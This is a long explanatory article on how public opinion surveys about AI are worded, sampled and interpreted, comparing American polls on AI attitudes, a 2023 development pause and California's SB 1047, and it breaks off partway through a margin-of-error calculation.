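# What public opinion surveys on AI risk measure, and how policy should use them

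## How a survey turns a question into a percentage

Public opinion surveys on artificial intelligence (AI) put the same questions to a sample of people and report the share who chose each answer. Polling firms, universities, newspapers and campaign groups run them. The questions range from everyday matters, such as chatbots at work, to whether governments should restrain AI companies and whether the technology could end human life. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) drew on a database that stops in 2023 and contains about 1,800 questions from 218 studies.

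Legislators and newspaper readers usually see the topline, the percentage a poll reports for all respondents to one question. Its meaning depends on whom the pollster asked and how exactly the question was worded. In a review published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, Dreksler and colleagues warn that results on AI shift heavily with both. Survey researchers learned most of what they know about these effects long before anyone polled on AI, from questions about crime, newspapers, driving and laws that did not exist.

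### From question to answer

Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski, in *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000), divide answering a survey question into four steps. A respondent has to understand the question, recall relevant considerations, form a judgement from them, and fit that judgement to one of the answers on offer. People make mistakes at every step, and the clearest evidence comes from factual questions, where answers can be checked against the correct one.

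Respondents misunderstand survey questions more often than one might expect. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) cites a test in which researchers asked television viewers what proportion of their evening viewing went on news programmes. Only one of the 246 respondents knew how to work out a proportion, and almost everyone who answered had misread the question. "AI" is a looser word than "proportion", so one person may think of a chatbot and another of a factory robot or a film.

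Earlier questions in a survey can affect what people report later. In the US National Crime Survey, a random half of one sample answered many attitude questions about crime and policing before reporting the crimes they had suffered. That half reported about 20% more personal crimes than the other half. Kalton and Schuman leave open whether the earlier questions helped people remember crimes or made them more eager to have something to report.

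The last step, fitting the judgement to the answer options, can shift answers further. In a telephone experiment on family income, some interviewers first asked whether it was more than $5,000 and raised the amount until the respondent said no. Others started at $25,000 and lowered the amount until the respondent said yes. The share of respondents reporting $15,000 or more was 37.5% with the rising sequence and 63.7% with the falling one.

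Unlike income, an opinion has no true value that someone could look up, so researchers instead use split-ballot experiments, which randomly give respondents different versions of a question. Because the assignment is random, a large gap between the groups' answers must come from the question. Kalton and Schuman acknowledge that this method shows that answers depend on the form of the question, but usually cannot show which form is better.

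### People who had no opinion until someone asked

Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) examined interviews in which the same Americans were asked the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, only about 65% of people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin. Yet the overall percentages barely moved, which made it hard to believe that so many people had been persuaded in both directions. Converse concluded that many of the answers were made up on the spot by people who had no view before being asked. Survey researchers now call such answers non-attitudes.

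Christopher Achen disputed this in 1975, arguing that even people with steady attitudes could give unstable answers to vague questions. His argument is weaker when the question is about something that doesn't exist. George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people whether Congress should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, a law the researchers had invented. A third of respondents gave a firm opinion for or against repeal, according to the University of Cincinnati news item *Vanity Fair* (2019).

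Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986), in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, ran a split-ballot experiment with three invented issues. They concluded that people give opinions on such issues largely because the question presses them to, and because of how interviewers handle a "don't know". People also give opinions on real but obscure legislation. In experiments that Kalton and Schuman report, 30% of respondents gave opinions on two proposed laws that few could have heard of, but 10% or less did when the question offered "no opinion" as an answer. Best and McDermott feared that pollsters could manufacture opinion on real policy as well as on fictions, so in *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions* they ran similar experiments on the USA Patriot Act, a law people had at least heard argued about.

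In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller argued that most people hold a loose mix of considerations, meaning reasons that would incline them one way or the other, and that many of these conflict. When a pollster calls, they answer from whichever considerations happen to come to mind. On this account, survey answers draw on reasons people already hold, even when they have no settled opinion.

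Suppose someone has eight considerations about a proposed AI law, five in favour and three against, and answers a survey question by thinking of three at random and going with the majority. Of the 56 possible sets of three, 40 contain at least two reasons in favour, so this person supports the law 71% of the time. If the previous question mentions lost jobs, which is one of their reasons against, their beliefs stay the same but they are certain to think of that reason. They then support the law only if the other two they think of are both in favour, which happens in 10 of 21 cases, or 48%.

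If Zaller is right, an unstable answer is still informative, because people are more likely to give the answer they have more reasons for. But it also means that surveys on the same issue can produce a range of percentages, with no single correct one, and the questionnaire partly determines where in that range the topline falls.

### Wording, order and framing

A wording effect is a change in answers caused by how a question or its answer options are phrased. Donald Rugg published the standard example in 1941. Some Americans heard the question "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" and others heard it with "forbid" instead of "allow". 62% would not allow the speeches, but only 46% would forbid them, even though refusing to allow a speech means forbidding it. *It Depends How You Ask*, a Macmillan textbook figure on the experiment, reproduces Rugg's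 explanation that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties plainer, so fewer people were willing to endorse it. Wording may affect polls on technology in the same way, because "ban", "pause", "not allow" and "restrict" can all describe roughly the same policy.

An order effect is a change in answers caused by what was asked or said earlier in the questionnaire. Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley discovered the most famous one in 1948. They asked people whether the United States should let reporters from communist countries come in and send home the news as they see it, and whether a communist country like Russia should let American reporters do the same. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser later repeated the experiment, and *Conditional Order Effects* (Smith, 1982) gives the counts. Of the people asked about communist reporters first, 57% (100 of 174) would admit them, compared with 76%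 (130 of 170) of those asked about American reporters first. Support for letting American reporters into Russia also fell, from 83% to 66%, when the question about communist reporters came first.

People who had claimed a right for their own side found it hard to refuse it to the other. Smith's breakdown supports this interpretation. Among those who would admit Russian reporters, nearly everyone wanted the same access for Americans, whichever question came first. Among those who would keep Russian reporters out, only 22% wanted access for Americans when the Russian question came first, compared with 40% when the American question did. So the earlier question influenced people through the answer they had given to it.

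An earlier question can move later answers towards it, but it can also move them away or have no effect. Kalton and Schuman describe a British experiment in which 34% of respondents thought driving standards in general had fallen. When the interviewer first asked about young drivers, the figure dropped to 27%, perhaps because people who had just complained about the young left them out of the general question. Many other experiments found no order effect, even between closely related questions. Smith reviewed nearly 50 studies and thought that "order effects" covered several different things, which researchers could demonstrate far more easily than predict.

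Framing effects overlap with both of these. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by which aspect of an issue is presented to the respondent, and it can occur even when the question's wording stays the same. In a study published in 1997, Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley showed students one of two television news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. Students who saw the rally covered as a matter of free speech were more willing to let the Klan hold rallies than students who saw it covered as a threat to public order. In Zaller's terms, the report had determined which considerations came to mind first.

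### The answers on offer

After settling on a question, a pollster has to choose a set of answers. "Do you agree or disagree?" is the easiest format to write and among the least reliable, because of acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Schuman and Presser measured acquiescence by putting two opposite statements to two random groups. One group heard that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and the other heard the reverse. Anyone who agrees with the first statement ought to disagree with the second. But Kalton and Schuman report that 59.6% agreed that individuals were more to blame, while only 43.2% disagreed that social conditions were. Depending on the statement used, a journalist could have written that most Americans blame the criminal or that most do not. A forced choice between the two statements avoids this problem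 because neither answer counts as agreeing.

Many people choose a middle option, such as "about the same" or "neither", when a survey offers one. Adding it raised the neutral share by 10 to 20 percentage points in one series of experiments and by 15 to 49 in another. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026) cites a recent Pew question about AI on which 37% chose the middle option. Leaving the option out increases the reported shares for both sides, but it is less certain whether the balance between them also changes. In the first series, the middle option drew from both sides in proportion to their size, so the ratio of supporters to opponents held steady. In the second, the ratio changed in two of three experiments with a three-point scale.

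Offering a "don't know" option also changes the percentages. Starting with a separate question, "Do you have an opinion on this?", typically moves another 20 to 25% of respondents into the no-opinion group. In most of Schuman and Presser's experiments, the split among the remaining respondents was about the same as it was without that question. Two polls can therefore find the same ratio of support to opposition for a law but report 60% and 45% support, because only one began by asking whether respondents had an opinion.

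Giving respondents a list of answers can also affect the result. In another of Schuman and Presser's experiments, respondents were given a card listing five things one might want from a job, and 59.1% chose important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. When other respondents answered in their own words, 21.3% said anything comparable, and nearly 60% of the answers were not on the card. A poll that asks people to choose their greatest worry about AI from a list measures how they rank the worries on that list.

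Experienced analysts therefore distrust absolute levels and look at differences, such as those between men and women or between this year and last. If the wording raises every percentage by ten points, the differences stay the same. Kalton and Schuman consider the assumption that wording shifts all answers equally often reasonable and sometimes false. On the job question, men seemed to value pay more than women did when they had the card, but the difference vanished when they answered freely. Kalton and Schuman advise asking about an important idea in several questions that differ in form, wording and context, and trusting the findings that appear in all of them.

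### What the margin of error covers

Polls of 1,000 people usually carry a note giving a margin of error of about three points. The figure comes from the arithmetic of random draws. If a share p of the whole population holds a view, and the pollster draws n people at random, the share in the sample will land somewhere near p, and in about 95 samples out of 100 it will land within

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

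For n = 1,000 and p = 0.5, the square root is 0.0158 and the margin is 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. The margin is widest at 50%; for a view that 10% of respondents hold, it is 1.9 points. It is also wider for subgroups. If 200 of the 1,000 respondents are under 30, the margin for that group is 6.9 points at 50%.

Comparing two polls adds the uncertainty of both:

margin for a difference = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

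With 1,000 people in each poll and shares near 50%, this formula gives a margin of 4.4 points. A rise in concern from 48% to 52% between two such polls could therefore occur by chance even if nobody had changed their mind. The same formula applies to split-ballot experiments. For the reporters questions, with 174 and 170 people, the margin is just under 10 points, so the 19-point gap is well outside it.

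The formula accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that the pollster reached everyone selected, that they all answered sincerely, and that the wording of the question did not affect their answers. A sample of 4,000 would halve the margin to about 1.5 points, but it would not reduce the 16-point gap between the two statements about crime.

### Who is in the sample

The formula also assumes a probability sample, in which people are selected at random with known chances, so that sampling error can be calculated. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, recruits its standing panel by writing to randomly chosen home addresses, which gives nearly every adult in the country some chance of selection. Some people who get a letter don't join, and they differ from those who do.

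Pollsters correct for this by weighting. Suppose people under 30 make up 20% of the population but only 100 of the 1,000 respondents. Each of them then counts as two people, and each of the other 900 counts as 0.89. If 40% of the young and 60% of the rest are worried about AI, the raw figure is 58% and the weighted figure is 56%. Unequal weights make the sample behave like a smaller one, here 900 people instead of 1,000, so the margin of error rises from 3.1 to 3.3 points. Weighting by age also doesn't correct for differences between the young people who chose to answer and those who didn't. If people who like answering surveys also tend to like new technology, the weighted figure will still be off.

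Opt-in panels are cheaper and much more common online. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed themselves up to answer surveys, usually for payment. No one knows how likely any given person was to join, so the margin-of-error formula lacks a firm basis for these surveys. Pew Research Center's view is that such polls can do about as well as traditional ones for some purposes, including elections, but can fail badly for others.

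In December 2023, The Economist and the polling firm YouGov published an opt-in poll in which 20% of young Americans agreed that "the Holocaust is a myth". The results made international news, according to Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024). In January 2024, Pew asked 5,140 members of its address-based panel the identical question. Among adults under 30, 3% agreed, the same share as in every other age group. The wording therefore could not explain the difference between 20% and 3%.

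Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* attributes the gap to "bogus respondents", people who click through a questionnaire as fast as they can to collect the reward. Pew's staff could not identify these people in the YouGov data, but inferred their presence from a pattern seen before. In a 2022 experiment, they asked an opt-in sample whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Of those who gave their age as under 30, 12% said yes, as did 24% of those who described themselves as Hispanic. Some may have picked an age or ethnicity that would get them past the screening questions and into a paid survey.

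Such respondents distort estimates of rare opinions the most. If a tenth of a sample answers yes or no at random, a view held by half the public still comes out at 50%, but a view held by 3% comes out at nearly 8%. Startling findings about small minorities are therefore the most at risk, and they are also the kind that get repeated. For this reason, Roser excluded opt-in polls from a comparison of American attitudes to AI.

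### Answers written by machines

Until recently, the false respondents were people or crude scripts. Leib Litman, who studies online samples, found that many suspected bots were people abroad with little English who filled in surveys for a living, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Their answers tended to be poor enough to detect. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) presented a respondent built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, the questions that survey firms plant to catch people who are not reading.

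Whether such agents are already answering real surveys is a separate question, and the early evidence came from people with an interest in the outcome. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) objects that completing a survey from a supplied link does not show that an agent can hold an account on a managed panel, build up a history there and stay unnoticed. One co-author works for Prolific, which supplies online respondents, and Rothschild used to advise the company. In April 2026 a team led by a Prolific researcher reported likely machine-written text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 firms, and in around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood replied that outsiders could not verify the claim because Prolific had not released its detection tool, as Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*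 reports.

The best measurement so far is Zhang, Walatka and colleagues' *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (October 2026). They tried 12 detection tests on 211 people whom they watched take the survey in person, and kept the five that humans almost never failed and AI agents often did. Only 2.4% of the verified humans failed any of the five. Across seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific, not clearly different from the rate for verified humans, to 41% on Mechanical Turk. Some of those failures may come from careless humans who paste in text, so the rates don't show exactly how many respondents were AI agents.

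The suspect responses also changed the results. When asked whether it is ethical to use AI to fill in surveys, the Mechanical Turk sample was far more permissive than the verified humans, and most of the difference disappeared when Zhang and colleagues removed the flagged answers. The expense of running a capable agent seems to be part of what protects the better platforms for now. One agent, whose designer knew all the tests in advance, escaped detection every time, but it took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid one dollar. That protection will weaken as models get cheaper, and it does little to stop someone who wants to shift a poll rather than earn money.

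The tests also don't reliably catch real people who consult a chatbot. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question. People have less reason to use a chatbot for tick-box questions, which supply most topline results. An AI agent cannot sign itself up to a panel that recruits by letter, but the panel's members can still use chatbots.

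## Five polls on whether AI is good or bad

Kalton and Schuman advised asking about an important matter in several forms and trusting the results that appear in all of them. There are now enough surveys of American attitudes to AI to try this. In November 2026 Max Roser, of the online publication Our World in Data, compared five recent polls, all based on probability samples. Quinnipiac University called random telephone numbers, and the other four pollsters questioned members of randomly recruited panels. The polls asked about different things in different words, and in every poll negative answers outnumbered positive ones.

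Negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all five polls. The gap was widest in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), at nearly six to one. The ratio was about four to one in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey run with Bentley University, and two to one in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 55% expected more harm and 34% expected more good. The gap was narrowest in the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll (2026).

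| Poll | Question | Answers | Sample and dates (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | How "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel" | More concerned than excited 52%; equally concerned and excited 37%; more excited than concerned 9%; no answer 1% | 3,488 adults, mostly online, 22–28 June |
| Gallup | Whether AI does more harm or more good | More harm than good 39%; equal amounts 52%; more good than harm 9% | 3,270 adults, online, 4–11 May |
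| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Over the next 10 years, "the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) on the U.S. will be…?" | Very negative 21%; somewhat negative 18%; equal 35%; somewhat positive 10%; very positive 8%; not sure 8% | 1,320 adults, online panel, 16 June–19 July |
| Quinnipiac University | For "your day-to-day life", whether AI will "do more good than harm or do more harm than good" | More harm 55%; more good 34%; no opinion 11% | 1,397 adults, telephone, 19–23 March |
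| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | Whether AI is good or bad for society | Bad 57%; good 42% | 2,545 adults, online panel, 9–13 October |

### The people in the middle

Pew, Gallup and Annenberg offered a middle answer, and between 35% and 52% of respondents chose it. Quinnipiac did not offer one, and 99% of respondents in the Ipsos poll answered "good" or "bad". The positive share was 9%, 9% and 18% in the polls with a middle answer, and 34% and 42% in the polls without one. The negative share varied less, from 39% to 57% across the five polls.

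The ratio of negative to positive answers falls from 5.8 in Pew's survey to 1.4 in the Ipsos poll. It would be similar in all five polls if the middle answer drew from both sides in proportion to their size, as it did in one series of older experiments. Suppose the same people had answered the Pew and Ipsos questions, and everyone who was more concerned than excited called AI bad for society. For 42% to call it good, people making up 33 of the 37 percentage points in Pew's middle group would have to do so. Many people who choose the middle may therefore be mild supporters with reservations. But the questions also differ in subject and date, and respondents weren't randomly assigned to them, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to the middle answer.

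Pew's pairing of "concerned" with "excited" probably matters too. Quinnipiac asked about the two feelings separately, and 80% said they were very or somewhat concerned about AI, while 35% were very or somewhat excited. These add up to 115%, so at least 15% were both. Someone can also think AI is good for society on balance and still feel more concerned than excited, as a patient might about an operation they chose to have.

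The headline "Most Americans are negative about AI" fits the Pew, Quinnipiac and Ipsos results but not the other two polls, where 39% were negative. Pew's figures alone would support two headlines that sound opposed: "89% of Americans are at least as concerned as excited" and "46% are at least as excited as concerned."

A safer conclusion is that negative views outnumber positive ones. Even the 15-point lead in the Ipsos poll far exceeds sampling error, which is about four points for a gap between two answers in a sample of that size. Strong views are also more often negative. According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% extremely good. Annenberg's respondents were more evenly split, with 21% expecting a very negative impact and 8% a very positive one.

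The Annenberg Public Policy Center also has some evidence that people hold these views before a pollster asks. It interviewed the same 1,241 people in February–March and June–July 2026. Their answers about AI's impact on the country correlated at 0.64 between the two rounds, where 1 would mean that the first answer predicted the second perfectly. If everyone had answered by tossing a coin, as in Converse's benchmark, the correlation would have been close to zero. Their reports of how often they used AI correlated at 0.66, so opinions on AI were about as steady as people's accounts of their own behaviour, although some people's actual use will have changed in four months.

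### Pew's trend and the change of wording

Pew Research Center has asked its question six times since 2021. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the results overall and by age.

| Survey | More concerned | Equally | More excited | More concerned, under 30 | More concerned, 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
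| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

Pew's 2021 question began by explaining that AI programs learn tasks people usually do, such as recognising speech or pictures, and then asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". From December 2022, Pew dropped the explanation and asked about "artificial intelligence (AI)". It presents all six results as one trend and notes the change in a footnote.

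The new wording is unlikely to have produced the rise in concern. In the first survey that used it, concern was only one point higher than before. The 14-point jump came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when the question stayed the same. The new wording could still have hidden a real change between the first two surveys, so starting the series in December 2022 is more cautious. From that point, concern rises from 38% to 52%, about as much as in the full series.

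Although the wording was identical, people may have had different things in mind when they answered. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, two weeks before Pew's second survey. By the following summer, many people probably thought of a chatbot when they heard "AI", where they would once have thought of a robot or nothing in particular. Some of the 14 points may come from people judging a different technology rather than changing their minds about the old one, and the survey can't distinguish the two.

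Overall concern has barely changed since 2023, but it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Each age group is much smaller than the full sample, so its figures are less precise, but concern among adults under 30 has risen in two successive surveys.

Other pollsters recorded a sharper turn against AI in the latest year. Gallup's share seeing more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, nearly back to its 2023 level of 40%. In Quinnipiac University's polls, the share expecting more harm than good rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, while the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Pew's two-point rise over roughly the same period is within sampling error. Pew may have found a smaller change because people who were already more concerned than excited could become much more worried without changing their answer to its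 question. The polls all show the same side as larger, but they differ on whether the public became more negative over that year.

### AI's effect on society and on oneself

In February 2026, Pew asked respondents what impact AI would have on society and on them personally over the next 20 years. For society, 40% expected a negative impact and 16% a positive one, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026). For themselves, the figures were 31% and 23%. The negative lead was 24 points for society and 8 points for respondents themselves, and the share who were not sure was 13% and 19%, respectively.

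Roser's title says that Americans are more negative than positive about AI "no matter how you ask". That is true of all five questions in the comparison, but not of a sixth question, from the Ipsos poll, about whether AI is good or bad for respondents personally. ABC News reports that 50% said good and 49% said bad, while 57% in the same survey called AI bad for society.

People often view AI more favorably in their own lives than in society, though not always. In November 2025, half of voters called AI a good thing in day-to-day life, but only 37% called it a good thing for society in general, according to Fox News' *Inside the 'good, bad and unthinkable' of artificial intelligence*. Quinnipiac University also asked about day-to-day life, yet 55% of its respondents expected more harm than good. They had just answered questions about how concerned they were about AI, whether it was moving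 faster than they expected and how far they trusted it, which may have brought their doubts to mind. Quinnipiac's respondents did fit the usual pattern on jobs, with 70% expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs but only 30% of those in work concerned that it would make their own job obsolete.

The word "society" may by itself lower the ratings. In October 2025, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked 2,519 adults how risky AI was. Nearly 49% said it was very or extremely risky for society, and 35% said the same about the average American. A danger to society would probably also endanger most of the people in it, so the gap may come from the wording. Respondents may think of elections and unemployment when asked about society, and of someone using a chatbot when asked about the average American.

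Questions about particular uses produce even larger differences. Quinnipiac's respondents expected more harm than good in education by 64% to 27%, but in health care they split 45% to 43%. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57% expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research and 16% a negative one, the one clear exception to the generally negative results. In its summer survey, 69% expected a negative impact on personal privacy and 6% a positive one.

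### Why Ipsos and Pew seemed to disagree in 2025

In 2025 Ipsos reported that 42% of Americans thought products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, and 41% thought the reverse. In Pew's survey from the same year, people who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by five to one. Journalists and policymakers cited both as measures of what Americans think about AI.

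The two results are compatible. Comparing only Pew's 50% and 10% leaves out the 38% who felt equally concerned and excited, many of whom could say AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks without contradicting themselves. Ipsos asked about products and services, which people mostly choose to use, while Pew asked about AI's spread through daily life. Ipsos also asked people whether they agreed with a favourable statement, so the tendency to agree with survey statements would have raised its figure.

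The research firm Second Raven offered a more ambitious explanation in *What Do People Really Think About AI?*. On 30 October 2025 it asked 500 American adults to respond to the Ipsos statement, and an AI interviewer then asked them what they had been picturing. Most had thought of tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Others mentioned virtual assistants, search algorithms, fitness trackers or medical tools, and some had imagined something futuristic they had never used.

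Second Raven then divided respondents by their reasons. Among those who spoke only about effects on individuals, 62% said the benefits were larger and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% of the sample who had considered at least some effects on society, such as lost jobs or surveillance, 31% said the benefits were larger and 39% disagreed. The firm concluded that what people were thinking about "entirely" determined their answers.

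The interviews can't establish that thinking about society lowers support, because people gave their reasons after they had given their answer. Someone who already disliked AI could easily cite job losses when asked to explain. The two groups may also have differed in age, work or politics. To show an effect, the firm would have had to prompt a random half of its sample to think about society first. The reversal is also uncertain. Thirty-six per cent of 500 is 180 people, and in a group that size the 8-point gap between 31% and 39% has a margin of error of about 12 points.

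Second Raven also didn't reproduce the result it set out to explain. In its own poll, 50% agreed and 20% disagreed, while Ipsos found a near tie, so the two polls probably used different samples or answer options. Second Raven has a commercial interest in its conclusion because it sells the AI-assisted interviews it recommends as the remedy.

Still, the comparisons between society and self suggest that part of its account is right. When the question was about the respondent instead of society, the positive share was seven points higher in Pew's survey and eight points higher in the Ipsos poll. Second Raven's two groups were 31 points apart. The questions are too different for an exact comparison, but much of that 31-point gap probably reflects differences between the people in the two groups, not just what they had in mind.

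### What people count as AI

In 2018, before most people had used a chatbot, the Centre for the Governance of AI studied what Americans thought the term "artificial intelligence" meant. It gave 2,000 people a list of ten technologies, all of which used AI or machine learning, and asked them to tick the ones that used "artificial intelligence". Randomly assigned groups saw "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics" instead. No group received a definition.

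Centre for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI* reports that 63% of those asked about AI counted virtual assistants such as Siri as AI, 64% counted social robots and 56% counted driverless cars. Fewer than half counted Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook's photo tagging or the recommendations on Netflix and Amazon. These answers suggest that people were more likely to count machines that talk or move as AI than software they used every day. One explanation is the "AI effect", in which people stop calling something AI once it becomes ordinary. People who do this would credit AI with few of its existing benefits.

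Part of the result comes from careless answering. Among people asked about robotics, only 62% ticked social robots and 68% industrial robots, although both names include "robots". Unusually fast or slow respondents were more likely to leave such boxes empty. If about a third of people miss obvious answers, 63% for virtual assistants may be close to the highest figure this format could produce, so the difference between Siri and Google Search is more informative than either percentage.

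Pollsters can narrow the meaning of "AI" by giving an example. In December 2025, the polling firm RMG Research asked 1,000 registered voters whether "AI programs like ChatGPT" were good or bad for America. Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025) reports that 41% said good and 40% said bad, a more favourable balance than in any of Roser's five polls. Naming a familiar product may explain some of the difference, but so may the choice of registered voters, the date or the word "America".

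### Does AI require careful management?

The statement "Robots and artificial intelligence are technologies that require careful management" has produced one of the highest figures in AI polling. It was first used in a 2017 Eurobarometer, a survey conducted for the European Commission. In 2018 the Centre for the Governance of AI tested versions about AI, robots or both on Americans. Around 83% agreed, with no significant difference between the versions. *Preliminary Survey Results* (Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues, 2023) reports that 91% of 4,000 Americans agreed with the AI version in early 2023.

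Respondents could totally agree, tend to agree, tend to disagree, totally disagree or say they didn't know. The format encourages acquiescence because it has no middle answer and no opposing statement, and Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that the item invites agreement. Reversing the statement would have measured acquiescence directly, but none of the 2018 versions reversed it.

Schuman and Presser's experiment on crime gives a rough idea of its size. If the gap between their two groups comes from people who agree with anything, such people make up 16.4% of respondents. Let a be that share and t the share of everyone else who really hold the view. Then

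share agreeing = a + (1 − a) × t

With 91% agreeing and a at 0.164, t is 0.89. If every automatic agreer would otherwise have disagreed, the harshest assumption, support falls to about 75%. Even then, real support would drop to half only if 41% of respondents were automatic agreers, two and a half times the share in the crime experiment. Acquiescence may therefore have inflated the figure, but it is unlikely to have created the majority.

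The vagueness of the statement is a bigger problem. People who want government licences for AI models can agree that AI requires careful management, and so can people who think companies should manage their own products. Even a strong opponent of regulation would hesitate to disagree. The 91% agreement therefore doesn't show support for any particular law.

The increase since 2018 is easier to interpret because the wording stayed the same, but "don't know" answers also fell by six points. Among people who gave an opinion, agreement rose from about 94% to about 97%. The share who "totally agree" rose more, from 52% to 71%. A constant tendency to agree would not explain that rise, unless people had become more emphatic in their answers generally.

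### Comparing countries

The careful-management item also shows how easily international rankings mislead. Centre for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* compares the 2018 American answers with those from the 2017 Eurobarometer. In these surveys, 82% of Americans and 88% of Europeans agreed, which put the United States near the bottom of the ranking. But 12% of Americans said they didn't know, compared with 5% across the European Union and 1% in the Netherlands. Among people with an opinion, 93% agreed in both the United States and the European Union.

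The share who totally agreed varied much more, from 38% in Malta to 75% in Sweden. Translation could explain some of this, since "careful management" may sound sterner in one language than another, but it can't easily explain why 59% totally agreed in Germany and only 43% in Austria. The Austrians may have been less worried about AI, or less inclined to choose the strongest answer on any scale, and a single question can't show which.

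In the 2023 survey, Dreksler and colleagues used professional translations and the same definition of AI in all eleven countries, but they used YouGov for the American sample and Deltapoll for the ten European ones. YouGov weighted its sample by age, gender, education, race and past votes, while the national samples in Europe were weighted only by age and gender. Sample sizes ranged from 438 in Sweden to 4,000 in the United States. Given these differences, the one-point gap between American and European agreement is much too small to be meaningful.

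Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026) covers 32 countries and finds Americans, Canadians, Australians and Britons more nervous and less excited about AI than people elsewhere. These countries share a language, so the pattern could partly reflect how "nervous" and "excited" sound in English. They also share a lot of news and entertainment, which could produce a real difference in opinion. Experience with AI differs too, with 49% of American workers saying it had saved them time at work, compared with an average of 62% across all the countries.

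Changes within a country are easier to interpret than gaps between countries, because how people in a country tend to answer probably stays much the same from one survey to the next. Total agreement that AI requires careful management rose in Europe too, from 53% in 2017 to 68% in 2023. These figures are not fully comparable, because the 2017 figure covers the whole European Union and a statement about robots and AI, while the 2023 figure covers ten countries and a statement about AI alone.

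## Support for a pause and for California's SB 1047 under different wordings

Almost everyone can agree that AI requires careful management, because agreeing doesn't commit them to anything. Questions about a specific proposal are more relevant to policy, and pollsters have asked about two proposals in enough different wordings to compare the results. The first was a six-month pause on developing the largest AI systems, which technology leaders called for in an open letter in March 2023. The second was Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), a 2024 California bill on the safety of large AI models. Changes in wording barely affected support for the pause, but they changed the result on SB 1047 from a large lead for supporters to a clear lead for opponents.

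### The 2023 pause

On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults whether they would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Respondents first read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for the pause, citing fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". Among respondents, 41% strongly supported a pause, 28% somewhat supported it, 13% opposed it and 18% were unsure.

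The obvious objection was that respondents had heard from only one side, and from impressive people. YouGov tested this a few days later with a split-ballot experiment on 1,000 adult citizens from its opt-in panel. A third got the question with no mention of the letter, a third got the original wording, and a third got the original wording plus what the letter's critics had said. Later that month, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 adults its own version of the question.

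| Poll (April 2023) | What respondents read first | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, first poll | More than 1,000 technology leaders want a pause and fear "profound risks" | 69% | 13% | 18% |
| YouGov, split ballot, bare version | Nothing | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| YouGov, split ballot, original version | The same as in the first poll | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| YouGov, split ballot, balanced version | The same, plus critics who say the letter overstated the risks and threatens research with "enormous" benefits | 60% | 20% | 20% |
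| Rethink Priorities | "Some" technology leaders want a pause, and other technology leaders disagree | 51% | 25% | 24% |

YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, "at least for the wording tested". (Rethink Priorities cites the bare version's result as 58%, which makes no difference to the argument.) The experiment was too small to support much more than that. With about 333 people per version, the margin for the difference between the bare and original versions is

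1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43/333 + 0.61 × 0.39/333) = 0.075

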